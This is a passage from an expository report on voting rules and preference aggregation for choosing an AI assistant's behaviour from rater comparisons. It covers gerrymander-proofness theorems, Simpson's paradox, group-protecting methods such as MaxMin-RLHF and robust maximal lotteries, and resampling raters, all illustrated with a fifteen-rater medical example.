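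In the medical example, one such rule would choose A if every rater names A, C (the referral to a doctor) if every rater names C, and B otherwise. Another would choose the most cautious behaviour that any rater names. Regrouping the raters does not change the result of either rule, because a single dissenting vote has its full effect on its group's result, which carries that effect into the final choice. For the same reason, both rules ignore how many raters support each option. Under the second rule, one rater who names C would override fourteen who name A.

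Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, asks whether rules that use full rankings do better. These rules take a ranking from each rater and return a collective ranking, with ties allowed in both. Besides representative consistency, Mori imposes three conditions. Weak Pareto requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the collective ranking places it higher. Anonymity again requires that the result not depend on which rater holds which ranking. Neutrality requires that if the developer swaps the labels of two responses on every ballot, they also swap places in the result.

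Mori proves that when there are four or more responses, no rule satisfies all four conditions. The proof builds on Chambers's theorem and assumes an unlimited supply of potential raters.

The Borda rule, which adds up a response's margins against all the others, meets every condition except representative consistency. Mori shows this failure with three raters. One puts X first and ranks all the other responses equally, one has no preference, and one puts Y first and ranks the others equally. In the pooled count, X and Y tie. If the developer groups X's supporter with the indifferent rater, their collective ranking puts X first, since the indifferent rater adds nothing to either side. The group-first count then assigns that ranking to both members, and X beats Y by two to one. The result changes because a group's ranking records which response it favours but not how strongly, so the indifferent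 rater is counted as a second supporter of X.

Grouping raters before counting can change the Borda winner in the medical example. A wins the pooled count with a score of +4 to B's +2. Suppose the developer separates the eight raters who prefer B to C from the seven who prefer C to B. Under Borda, the eight collectively rank the behaviours B-A-C and the seven rank them C-A-B. Replacing each rater's ballot with their group's ranking gives B a score of +2, A 0 and C −2, so B wins even though the raters' own preferences are unchanged.

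With only two responses, exactly one rule satisfies Mori's conditions. If all raters prefer the same response, that response wins, and otherwise the two tie. Under this rule, an 8–7 vote and a 14–1 vote are both ties. Dividing the raters into groups cannot change the result, but the rule is of little use to a developer who has to choose one of the responses.

Two rules remain when there are three responses. One builds its tiers from the top. Its top tier contains every response that at least one rater ranks first, the next tier contains every response that at least one rater ranks highest among those left, and so on. The other rule builds its tiers from the bottom in the same way. For the fifteen raters, both rules produce a three-way tie, because A, B and C each have some raters who rank them first and others who rank them last.

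Even these rules fail when there are four responses. Suppose three raters rank the responses A-B-D-C, A-C-B-D and B-A-C-D. When the tiers are built from the top, the pooled count puts A and B in the first tier and C and D in the second, because the first rater prefers D to C. If the developer counts the first two raters as a group, their collective ranking is A, then B and C together, then D. Neither this ranking nor the third rater's puts D above C, so combining the two places C ahead of D instead of level with it.

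Numbers are easier to recombine than rankings, because replacing each person's number with their group's average does not change the overall average. Mori therefore considers preferences that include some information about strength, based on how a person would choose between gambles over the responses. These preferences show whether someone's second choice is nearly as good as their first, but do not give different people a common unit of measurement. The result is even more restrictive with this added information, and three responses are enough for the impossibility.

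Scaling each person's values from 0 to 1 and then adding them does not fix the problem, for the same reason that Borda does not. If a group has one supporter and one indifferent member, the method rescales the group's collective preference to full strength, and the second stage then counts it twice.

Chambers's *An axiomatic theory of political representation* considers rules that satisfy unanimity, anonymity and representative consistency. It shows that if such a rule calculates its result from the proportions of people who vote for each option, then either the proportions make no difference or every difference in them must show up in the result. So each group has to report its exact vote shares and its size, not just its winner. In the medical example, Group 1 would report 60% for A over B from five raters, and Group 2 would report 40% from ten. The weighted average is 46.7%, the same as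 in the pooled count. A developer can therefore study groups separately without affecting the decision, as long as the final step adds up their votes.

Mori's theorem has limited practical meaning because it covers every possible set of rankings and every possible division. It gives no estimate of how often a particular division changes a result, and it requires whole rankings to match, though a developer may care only about the winner. It does show what dropping each condition would allow. Without weak Pareto, a rule could always declare a complete tie. A rule that could treat raters differently could follow the most senior rater present. Without neutrality, a rule could keep a fixed priority list of rankings and adopt the highest one that any rater holds.

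A more familiar rule of this last kind, for two responses, keeps an assistant's current behaviour if even one rater strictly prefers it to the alternative. Mori describes this as protecting the status quo. For most decisions about an assistant's behaviour, giving up representative consistency seems better. The developer then has to justify the division of raters into groups in the same way as the choice of a target population.

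### When both groups agree but the pool does not

Even when both groups choose the same response, the pool can choose a different one. In the medical example, both groups choose A and the pool chooses B under the maximin rule, which picks the response whose worst defeat is smallest.

| Raters | A against B | A against C | B against C | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3–2 | 3–2 | 5–0 | A |
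| Group 2 | 4–6 | 7–3 | 3–7 | A |
| All fifteen | 7–8 | 10–5 | 8–7 | B |

In Group 1, A beats both alternatives, so it is the Condorcet winner. Group 2 has no Condorcet winner because its majorities form a cycle, but A wins there because its loss to B is only 6–4, while B and C each have a 7–3 loss. When the developer pools the votes, B beats C because Group 1's unanimous preference for B over C outweighs B's loss to C in Group 2. B also beats A because A's one-vote lead in Group 1 is smaller than its two-vote deficit in Group 2. B is therefore the Condorcet winner in the pool.

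Reinforcement requires that a response chosen by two separate groups also win when the groups are counted together. In a 1978 paper, Young and Levenglick proved that every rule that always selects the Condorcet winner, not just maximin, violates reinforcement for some set of votes.

Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, give a short proof with nine raters that a rule that follows the Condorcet winner violates reinforcement. Six of the raters form a perfect cycle, with two ranking X-Y-Z, two Y-Z-X and two Z-X-Y. Each response beats one rival 4–2 and loses to the other 2–4. The rule has to choose at least one response from this group, and we can assume that X is chosen, perhaps in a tie. In the other group, two raters rank X-Z-Y and one ranks Z-X-Y, so X is the Condorcet winner and the rule chooses it again. But among all nine raters, Z beats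 both X and Y 5–4, so the rule has to choose Z alone, even though it chose X in both groups. If the rule had chosen Y or Z from the cycle instead, the same argument would work with the labels changed.

Young and Levenglick's argument leads to an example with thirteen voters. After the economist Hervé Moulin asked in a 2022 lecture for the smallest possible number, Brandt and colleagues used a program that checks large systems of logical conditions to show that three candidates and eight voters are enough to produce the conflict. They also constructed a version of maximin with an elaborate tie-breaking system that satisfies reinforcement for up to seven voters, so eight is the minimum. That version treats the candidates unequally. If a rule must treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, the conflict appears with five voters.

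The five-voter argument uses a common number of raters for one item. It relies on reinforcement, which requires that combining two groups keep exactly the responses both groups chose, if there are any. Suppose two raters rank three responses X-Y-Z and Y-X-Z. A rule that treats the responses alike must choose both X and Y or neither. It can't choose Z, because Z would then remain a winner after adding a rater who ranks Z-X-Y, even though majorities of those three raters prefer X to Y and X to Z. The pair's choice is therefore a tie between X and Y. Now suppose three other raters form a cycle, with the rankings X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, so that all three responses must tie. Combining the pair with the cycle should leave exactly X and Y tied. But among the five raters, X beats both Y and Z 3–2 and must win alone.

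The result is a reason to avoid majority rules only if reinforcement is a reasonable requirement. Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Split Cycle*, reject a closely related requirement, participation, which says that if X is winning and new voters who prefer X to Y arrive, the winner must not change to Y. They call participation "problematic" when majorities form a cycle. Besides preferring X to Y, the new voters may strengthen a third response that beats X, or weaken one that was keeping Y from winning, and it is then reasonable for Y to win.

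The same reply applies to reinforcement in the medical example. In Group 2 alone, A wins under maximin. Adding the three Group 1 raters who rank the behaviours A-B-C makes A the Condorcet winner, beating B 7–6 and C 10–3. Adding the other two, who rank them B-C-A, makes B the winner. Neither addition gives anyone reason to complain, since the three raters who put A first helped A and the two who put A last helped B, yet together the additions violate reinforcement.

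Holliday and Pacuit propose a weaker requirement, positive involvement, under which a winning response must keep winning when new voters arrive who all rank it first. Maximin meets this requirement, and so does their own rule, Split Cycle, which discards the narrowest majority in each cycle. Brandt and colleagues are more sympathetic to reinforcement. They point out that the nine-rater proof applies it only when X is the Condorcet winner in one of the groups, and consider this use "particularly compelling". The medical example fits this description, since A is the Condorcet winner in Group 1. But a response can be a group's Condorcet winner even when many members rank it last, as two of Group 1's five members do with A. Their votes make B the winner in the pool.

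A developer who considers reinforcement essential can use a scoring rule, such as plurality or Borda, which gives each response a fixed number of points for its place in each rater's ranking. If two groups each give the same response the most points, the combined group does too, because the points add up. Brandt and colleagues cite a 1975 theorem by Young that, under mild conditions, only scoring rules satisfy reinforcement. The conditions are that the rule treats all voters equally and all candidates equally, and that a sufficiently large group always outweighs a small one.

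Borda therefore satisfies reinforcement but not representative consistency. Reinforcement applies only when the groups agree, and in the medical example they disagree under Borda, with Group 1 choosing B and Group 2 choosing A.

Chebotarev and Shamis (1997), in *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, survey more than forty theorems that single out a voting method by its properties. Reinforcement is among the conditions that identify Borda, plurality and approval voting. It also appears in Young and Levenglick's theorem about the Kemeny rule, which may seem surprising because Kemeny always ranks a Condorcet winner first. The rule chooses the ranking with the fewest total disagreements with the raters' pairwise preferences. It satisfies reinforcement for whole rankings, meaning that if two groups produce the same ranking, pooling them produces that ranking too. In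 the medical example, Kemeny ranks the behaviours A-B-C for Group 1 and A-C-B for Group 2. Both rankings put A first, but because they differ, reinforcement allows the pooled ranking to be B-A-C.

Maximal lotteries also satisfy a version of reinforcement. A maximal lottery chooses a response at random, with probabilities that no other choice beats on average. If the same probabilities are optimal in two groups, they do not lose on average to any response in either group. They therefore cannot lose when the two groups' margins are added, so they are also optimal in the pool.

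This version of reinforcement does not apply to the medical example, because the groups have different lotteries. Group 1 chooses A with certainty. Group 2 gives A and B probabilities of 0.4 each and C a probability of 0.2. The pool chooses B with certainty. If a developer instead drew one of the fifteen raters at random and used the lottery of that rater's group, A would have a 60% chance, B 27% and C 13%.

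### Uneven exposure and Simpson's paradox

Every group can also favour one response while the combined data favour another when raters never compare X and Y with each other. This reversal does not depend on cycles or on the choice of voting rule. Suppose a developer tests both X and Y against Z, the assistant's current response, and collects 100 comparisons for each. Some raters are new users and some are long-time users.

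| Raters | X preferred to Z | Y preferred to Z |
|---|---|---|
| New users | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Long-time users | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Everyone | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

X does ten percentage points better than Y against Z among both new and long-time users. Y still leads 70 to 50 overall, entirely because of the mix of raters. New users are much more likely than long-time users to prefer any alternative to Z, and they supplied 80 of Y's comparisons but only 20 of X's.

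If a reward model ignores the groups, its best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores for all 200 comparisons place Y above X by 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% chance that a rater prefers Y to X. Fitting each group separately would instead favour X in both, with a 69% chance of beating Y among new users and 61% among long-time users. All these percentages are predictions from comparisons with Z. Raters' preferences can form cycles, so a direct vote between X and Y could turn out differently.

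This reversal is Simpson's paradox. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, define it as a clear preference in both of two groups that disappears or reverses in the combined data. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be X's success rates in the two groups, $C_1$ and $C_2$ those of Y, and $\mu$ and $\nu$ the overall rates for X and Y. The paradox occurs when

$$A_1>C_1,\quad A_2>C_2,\quad\text{but}\quad \mu\le\nu$$

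or when the same happens with X and Y exchanged. A well-known case comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Overall, the university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but the pattern of discrimination disappeared when researchers looked at each department separately. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to enter.

Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, derive two necessary conditions for the paradox. Group membership must be correlated with the thing being compared, and the outcome must differ between groups. Both conditions hold in the example, since new users judged Y more often than X and preferred the new response to Z more often than long-time users did. The conditions are not sufficient, so uneven exposure does not always produce a reversal.

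The remedy is to give the groups the same weights for both responses. If new users have weight $w$, the averages are $90w+40(1-w)$ for X and $80w+30(1-w)$ for Y. X is ten points ahead whatever $w$ is. With $w = 1/2$, X has 65% and Y has 55%.

Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay caution that the same data can call for either the separate tables or the combined one, depending on the question. Here the separate rates are clearly the better guide to which response raters like more, because the imbalance came from the developer's decision about whom to show each response. The combined table correctly shows how often each response won during the test, but that is of little interest to a developer choosing between X and Y for all users.

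The paradox cannot occur when every rater judges X against Y directly. Let $n_g$ be the number of votes in group $g$ and $x_g$ the share of them for X. X's overall share is

$$\frac{\sum_g n_g x_g}{\sum_g n_g}$$

X's share of the pooled votes is an average of its shares in the groups, so if X has more than half the votes in every group, it also has more than half overall, even if the groups differ greatly in size. Each comparison shows the rater both responses, so no group can see Y more often than X, and Alipourfard and colleagues' first condition is not met. In the medical example, A wins both groups under maximin and then loses the pooled count to B, but Group 2 had preferred B to A by 6–4 in the direct contest.

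## Methods that protect each group, and how they depend on the grouping

Majority rule is easiest to accept when people who lose one vote can expect to win others. Suppose a developer settles a hundred questions with the same fifteen raters, always by 8–7. If the sides change at random from vote to vote, each rater wins about 53 times. If the same seven raters are always the minority, they lose all hundred votes. When their share of the panel already matches their share of the population, neither reweighting the raters nor using another majority rule would help them. Several researchers have therefore proposed methods that replace the majority's choice with one that leaves no group too badly served. These methods require dividing raters into groups, and the choice of groups can change the result as much as the choice of method.

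### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model $r_g$ to each group's comparisons. They then train the language model $\pi$ for whichever group is doing worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ \Big(\text{average of } r_g(y) \text{ over responses } y \text{ from } \pi\Big)-\text{penalty for drift}$$

If the average reward is 0.9 in one group and 0.2 in another, the objective rises only when the second group's average improves. The developer does not need to know the groups in advance, because an algorithm called expectation–maximisation searches for them. It alternates between assigning each vote to the reward model that best predicts it and refitting each reward model to the votes assigned to it.

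One objection to a single reward model is that it fits an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how many votes each group supplied. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the single model's parameters must differ from those of a group's own reward model by at least $\epsilon(1-\eta)/4D$, where $\eta$ is the group's share, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are and $D$ limits the size of the features. For equally distinctive groups, the bound is nine times as large for a group with a tenth of the votes as for one with nine tenths. But no single model, including one trained by the max-min method, can be ideal for two groups whose ideal models differ. The theorem shows that a minority loses out under averaging, but helping the worst-off group first needs a separate ethical justification.

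In their demonstration with film reviews, the minority could be protected with little loss to the majority. The majority wanted positive reviews, the minority wanted short ones, and neither group cared much about the other's preference. Ordinary RLHF made the reviews positive but not short, even though short positive reviews would have satisfied both groups. In the medical example, the groups' preferences conflict, so a gain for one can be a loss for the other.

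Finding the worst-off group also requires comparing rewards between groups, which votes alone do not allow. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so raising all of one group's scores equally could make another group look worst off. Suppose the developer fits a model to each group of the fifteen raters and sets each group's average score to zero. Ignoring the drift penalty, the max-min policy then always gives the plain answer (A). If the developer instead sets each group's favourite answer to zero, so that scores measure losses from the favourite, the policy gives A 47% of the time and the answer with a warning (B) 53% of the time. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, acknowledge the problem and address it by restricting which reward functions the model may use, which is also a convention.

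They also repeated the film-review experiment with minority shares from 1% to 20% and found that the smaller the minority, the worse the trained model served it. The minority had to make up about 20% of the data before the method brought it near parity with the majority. The error bound for a group's reward model shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons from that group, so a group that supplies 1% of the data has a bound ten times as wide as the whole pool would. If that group is the worst off, the method trains on a reward model that may be mostly noise.

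Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy is to learn a common set of features from everyone's comparisons and estimate only a few weights on those features for each group. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this raised the win rate by up to 20% over the original method, with the clearest advantage for small minorities. Their method carries the same risk as partial pooling, since the common features may omit a preference that only the small group holds. Identifying the worst-off group also takes extra data. In their analysis, the extra amount grows as $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ measures the smallest difference between groups, so halving that difference requires sixteen times as much extra data.

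### Robust lotteries

Win rates don't have an arbitrary zero point, and Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, use them to protect groups without any reward model. They begin with the maximal lottery, the random choice that no response beats on average in the pooled count, and ask what happens if the groups' weights are wrong. Let $m_g(x,y)$ be the margin of $x$ over $y$ in group $g$, as a share of its raters, and let $w^0$ be the groups' weights in the data. The robust lottery is the set of probabilities $p$ that solves

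$$\max_{p}\ \min_{w}\ \min_{y}\ \sum_{x}\sum_{g} p(x)\,w_g\,m_g(x,y)\quad\text{with}\quad \tfrac12\sum_g |w_g-w^0_g|\le\rho$$

Each weighting that satisfies the last condition gives a table of margins, and the paper calls the set of these tables the ambiguity set. The lottery must perform well under every table in the set. The radius $\rho$ is the share of the total weight that may move between groups. At $\rho=0$ the weights are fixed and the result is the ordinary maximal lottery. At $\rho=1$ all the weight may move to any one group, so the lottery must do as well as possible in the group where it does worst. An average margin of $v$ corresponds to a win rate of $\tfrac12+\tfrac12 v$. No lottery can guarantee a win rate above 50%, because an opponent could use the same lottery.

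In the medical example, B stops being the Condorcet winner if Group 1's share falls from a third to below 28.6%. The robust lottery therefore always chooses B up to $\rho=0.048$, which is less than one rater's share of the pool. At $\rho=0.1$, it chooses B with probability 82%, A with 14% and the referral to a doctor (C) with 4%.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 37,109 votes on 23 chat models from LMArena (now called Arena). They grouped the votes by the language of the prompt because the data contained no other information about the voters. The ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery at $\rho=1$ spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes not used in the calculation, a larger $\rho$ raised the win rate in the worst-served language and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. They found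 the same pattern in the HUMAINE data, with 15 models and voters grouped by ethnicity.

The lotteries' win rates also fell less on new votes. On LMArena, the overall win rate was about 6 percentage points lower on held-out votes than on the votes used in the calculation at $\rho=0$, but only about 2 points lower at $\rho=1$. This is probably because a single winner often owes part of its lead to luck, while a mixture spreads that risk. The smaller drop is reassuring because the groups' own margins are noisy. The 2,565 votes on Chinese prompts are only about ten per pair of models, compared with about a hundred for English, and HUMAINE's smallest ethnic group supplied about thirteen per pair. At $\rho=1$, margins based on so few votes can decide the lottery as easily as the English ones.

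The paper also derives a value of $\rho$ from the data. With $K$ groups and $n$ sampled raters, a radius of

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

With the radius $\rho$ given by the formula (capped at 1), the set of weights covers the true weights with probability at least $1-\delta$. If each LMArena vote counts as one sampled rater, 95% confidence requires a radius of only 0.025. A developer who chooses $\rho=1$ for that data is therefore making a decision about fairness, since uncertainty about the languages' shares would justify very little protection. The formula also treats the margins within each group as known, so it ignores the sampling error in comparisons with only ten votes. For fifteen raters in two groups, it gives the maximum radius of 1.

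### The same fifteen raters, divided four ways

At $\rho=1$ the sizes of the groups no longer matter, so the result depends on how the developer divides the raters into groups. The table gives the robust lottery for four divisions of the fifteen raters. The last three columns show the win rate that the lottery, A alone and B alone each guarantee in their worst group.

| Division | A | B | C | Lottery | A alone | B alone |
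|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 46.7% | 50% |
| Groups 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 47% | 40% | 30% |
| Those who prefer B to C, and the rest | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 | 41% | 37.5% | 0% |
| One group for each ranking | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |

With Groups 1 and 2, B does badly because Group 2 prefers C to B by 7–3, a win rate of only 30% for B. A loses to B by 6–4 in Group 2, so A alone guarantees 40%. Mixing in some B and C raises the guarantee to 47%. The mixture is worse for the pool as a whole, because it also guarantees only 47% in the pooled count, where B guarantees 50%.

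The third division also has two groups, of eight and seven raters, but under it the lottery never draws C and is nearly three times as likely to draw B. With five groups, the raters within each group all agree on one ranking. If the opponent is a group's favourite, the lottery ties when it draws the favourite and loses otherwise. A tie counts as half a win, so the lottery's win rate in that group is half the favourite's probability. A, B and C are each the favourite of at least one group, so the best lottery draws each with probability one third, which guarantees a win rate of half that, or 16.7%.

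Khalaf and colleagues prove that enlarging the ambiguity set can never raise the guarantee, and at $\rho=1$ splitting a group enlarges the set. The fall from 47% to 16.7% reflects disagreement that the averages in the larger groups had hidden, not a drop in the raters' satisfaction. For the same reason, a developer could make a system look fairer by reporting its worst result over a few large groups.

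### A share of the output for each favourite

A developer could instead divide the output in proportion to support, so that a behaviour a fifth of raters like best appears about a fifth of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this population-proportional alignment. Each group consists of the raters who share a first choice, so the developer needs no demographic labels.

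Pairwise votes do not reveal how many people rank a response first, but they set an upper limit. Raters who rank A first vote for it in every contest, so their share cannot exceed A's lowest vote share in any contest. If $u_y$ is this limit for response $y$, the rule gives $y$ the probability

$$\pi(y)=\frac{u_y}{\sum_z u_z}$$

For the fifteen raters, the limits are 7/15 for A, 8/15 for B and 5/15 for C. The rule gives A 35%, B 40% and C 25%, while their true shares of first choices are 47%, 33% and 20%. A's supporters get the smallest fraction of their proportional share, three quarters. This fraction is never below one divided by the sum of the limits, a bound the developer can compute from the votes alone.

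The rule conflicts with majority rule by design. A method that always gives a Condorcet winner 100% leaves nothing for anyone else's favourite, and Kim and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy both requirements. Their compromise multiplies each $u_y$ by $e^{\beta u_y}$ before dividing. At $\beta=0$ it is the proportional rule, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the maximin rule, which always picks a Condorcet winner. At $\beta=10$ it gives A 29%, B 65% and C 6% in the medical example.

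In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional rule's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard RLHF. But every group of fans got at least 49% of its proportional share, while RLHF left some groups with nothing. The gain was smaller in a test with a language model and preferences about writing style, where the worst-served group received 50% of its share, compared with 38% under direct preference optimisation. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons for that test and classified the trained model's responses, so the test provides little evidence about human raters.

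When raters are grouped by first choice, the groups depend on which responses are listed. Suppose the developer adds a paraphrase of B that raters cannot tell from the original, so they split evenly between the two. The limits for B and its copy are each one half, and together they now get 56% of the probability instead of B's 40%. A falls to 26% and C to 19%, even though no rater's preferences have changed. Robust lotteries don't have this weakness. Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding copies of a response that do no better than the original leaves the probabilities of all the other responses unchanged.

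### Consensus across opinion groups

The public platform Polis uses groups to find statements that people on different sides accept. Participants write short statements about how something should work and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used it to write a constitution for a language model with 1,002 American adults, in a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. They scored each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus, also called group-informed consensus:

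$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

One method scores a statement by estimating the chance that a random member of each group would agree with it, then multiplying these chances together. If 95% of one group and 60% of another agree, the score is 0.57. A statement with 78% support in both groups scores 0.61 and ranks higher, even though it would lose a pooled vote to the other statement if the first group were twice as large as the second.

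The groups come from the participants' votes. Polis's standard method first reduces each participant's votes to two coordinates that preserve as much of the variation as possible (principal components analysis). It then sorts the points into clusters around a few centres (k-means). Huang and colleagues report two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 members, which is 92 more in total than the stated number of participants.

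They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time, which put the cut-off at 0.723. The agreement needed to reach that score depends on the number of groups. If support is equal across groups, each group needs about 85% agreement when there are two groups and about 94% when there are five.

In the medical example, using finer groups changes the ranking. Suppose each rater accepts their top two behaviours. With Groups 1 and 2, B scores 0.60, A 0.42 and C 0.28. If the developer separates the raters who prefer B to C from the rest, A and B tie at 0.43. With one group for each ranking, each behaviour is rejected by everyone in at least one group, so all three tie at zero.

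*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process still involves a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern the model. The objection is partly right. A statement with 95% support in one group and 77% in the other passes the cut-off, even though nearly a quarter of the second group did not support it, and a principle that only a minority wants cannot pass. But the formula does stop a large group from imposing a principle that most of a smaller group rejects, which a pooled majority vote would allow. This protection only applies if the smaller group's votes on the posted statements set it apart.

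Huang and colleagues reported that the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed similarly on language, mathematics and helpfulness tests. They did not compare it with a model trained on a constitution chosen by a pooled vote on the same statements, so the result does not show what the group formula contributed.

### Groups that pooled totals cannot reveal

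A developer who has kept only the total votes for each pair may be unable to recover the groups. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues give an example with six chat models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In the other, users are split evenly among ten different rankings, all of which place f fourth. In both populations, every model beats each of those later in the alphabet by 60–40, so a Bradley–Terry leaderboard ranks them in alphabetical order.

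Suppose users try the top three models. In the second population, everybody finds their favourite among a, b and c. In the first, 40% of users find only the three models they like least, and putting f near the top would help them. The developer cannot tell from the pairwise totals which population is the real one. In both populations, the proportional rule of Kim and colleagues gives model a 23% of the probability and each of the other models 15%. In the first population, 62% of the probability therefore goes to four models that nobody ranks first.

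Haghtalab and colleagues want leaderboards to satisfy local stability, which requires that at most a fraction $1/k$ of users prefer some excluded model to all of the top $k$. The first population violates this at $k=3$, because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to a, b and c. Their algorithm builds the top $k$ in rounds. Each round adds a few models that suit many of the users not yet satisfied, then sets aside the users who are now satisfied. Each user compares several pairs of models, so the data show which preferences occur together in the same person.

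The proven guarantee is weak because, when the aim is one set of $k$ models, it allows the dissatisfied fraction to reach a little over $16/k$. This exceeds 1 for a top ten, so the guarantee rules out nothing there. The simulations are more encouraging. With artificial users modelled on LMArena's prompt categories, the Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and top five when users within each category were very similar, and for the top five when they were moderately similar. The new rankings never violated it. But the simulation built in the clusters of users. The algorithm also has to choose the pairs as people vote, so a developer cannot apply it to existing data. A developer can, however, easily store an anonymous identifier with each vote.

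### Objections and replies

Noise is a particular problem for methods that look for the worst-off group. Suppose 60% of each of five groups approve of an assistant's behaviour, and the developer asks twenty people from each group. The lowest of the five results will on average be about 47%, so a developer using such a method will try to help a group that is no worse off than the others. The best remedy is to recruit more raters from small groups, and a cheaper one is to share information between groups. A developer can also require a minimum number of votes before a group gets protection, although this leaves out the smallest groups.

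Another objection is that protection gives small groups too much influence. In the lottery with five groups, the three raters who rank C first give it a third of the probability, although C loses both its contests in the pooled count. Each of them has more than twice the influence of a rater who ranks A first. Defenders can reply that seven people who lose every vote have no influence under majority rule, and that the method is meant to give such groups some extra weight. This is convincing when the group has a reasonable claim, but a max-min method helps whichever group is hardest to please. If one group of users enjoys abuse of another, its dissatisfaction should not count as a reason to provide that abuse. A developer therefore has to decide which behaviours are unacceptable before protecting anyone's preference among the rest.

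Protection can also be a matter of degree. Besides a smaller $\rho$, a developer can use the weighted power means that Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, include among their objectives. If group $g$ has weight $w_g$ and satisfaction $s_g$, the developer maximises

$$\Big(\sum_g w_g\, s_g^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

A developer can combine the groups' satisfaction using a power mean with exponent $p$, weighting each group by its size. At $p=1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the satisfaction of the worst-off group. Suppose one behaviour gives both groups 0.6, while another gives 0.9 to two thirds of the raters and 0.4 to the others. The first scores 0.6 at every $p$. The second is better at $p=1$, where it scores 0.73, but worse at $p=-5$, where it scores 0.49. The developer must still measure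 satisfaction on a scale that means the same in every group.

The hardest objection to answer is that someone must decide how to group the raters. Even if an algorithm forms the groups, someone must still choose the number of clusters, the list of statements or the list of responses. The clusters may also be wrong. In a small simulation in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026), clustering only partly recovered three known groups of raters.

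Shapira and colleagues describe a method that doesn't require grouping raters. They train a collection of reward functions so that, for each pair of responses, the fraction of functions that prefer one matches the fraction of raters who do. The developer can then draw a function at random or show users several answers. This preserves an 8–7 split without identifying the eight raters. But the two populations of chat-model users have identical pairwise fractions, so a collection that matches one also matches the other. The collection could therefore match every fraction in a population with two kinds of user while representing ten kinds that aren't in it.

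A defender of protection can answer that the pooled count also depends on a choice of grouping, because it treats all the raters as one group. By Mori's theorem, every reasonable ranking rule for four or more responses involves this choice. The developer can fix the groups before the vote and also calculate the result for a few other plausible divisions to see how much the choice matters. In the medical example, the robust lottery gives A at least a 70% chance under both two-group divisions and 0% when all the raters are pooled, so whether to protect groups at all matters more here than which of those two divisions to use.

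## Testing whether the result survives new samples and lost votes

Even after a developer has decided whom the raters represent, how to count their votes and whether to protect groups, the result depends on which people took part. Another set of raters from the same population might choose a different response. The developer can estimate this risk by resampling the raters, which imitates recruiting again. It also helps to know the smallest number of votes whose loss would change the winner.

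### Repeated votes from the same person

Suppose 1,500 raters each make 20 comparisons between plain and cautious answers, or 30,000 in total. Someone who likes warnings in medical answers probably likes them in financial answers too, so a rater's twentieth comparison adds less information than a first comparison from somebody new. Each rater's comparisons therefore form a cluster, just as raters at the same company can. With $m$ comparisons per rater and a correlation of $r$ between any two of them, the variance of the overall vote share grows by the same factor as before:

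$$1+(m-1)r$$

If each vote has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of one rater's total is $m\sigma^2$ from the separate votes plus $m(m-1)r\sigma^2$ from the correlation between them. Dividing this sum by $m\sigma^2$, the variance if the votes were independent, gives the factor $1+(m-1)r$. With $m=20$ and $r=0.1$ the factor is 2.9, so the 30,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 10,300 independent ones. A lead of 50.7% to 49.3% is 2.4 standard errors from a tie if the developer treats every comparison as independent, but only 1.4 once the correlation is included.

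Asking the same people for more comparisons soon adds little information. However many comparisons these 1,500 raters make, they can't be worth more than $1{,}500/r$, or 15,000, independent ones. An uneven workload reduces the information further. If half the raters made 2 comparisons each and the other half made 38, the total would still be 30,000, but the factor would be about 4.5. The comparisons would then be worth only about 6,600 independent ones. Public leaderboards may well have similarly uneven workloads, since some people vote once and others vote constantly.

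### Resampling whole raters

To imitate a new round of recruitment, the developer draws 1,500 raters at random from the original 1,500, putting each one back before the next draw. Some raters appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. Each draw adds all of that rater's comparisons to the new pool. The developer repeats the whole analysis on this pool, including any filtering, weighting and model fitting, and records the winner. The developer does this about a thousand times, drawing a new pool each time. The share of pools that each response wins shows how repeatable the result is.

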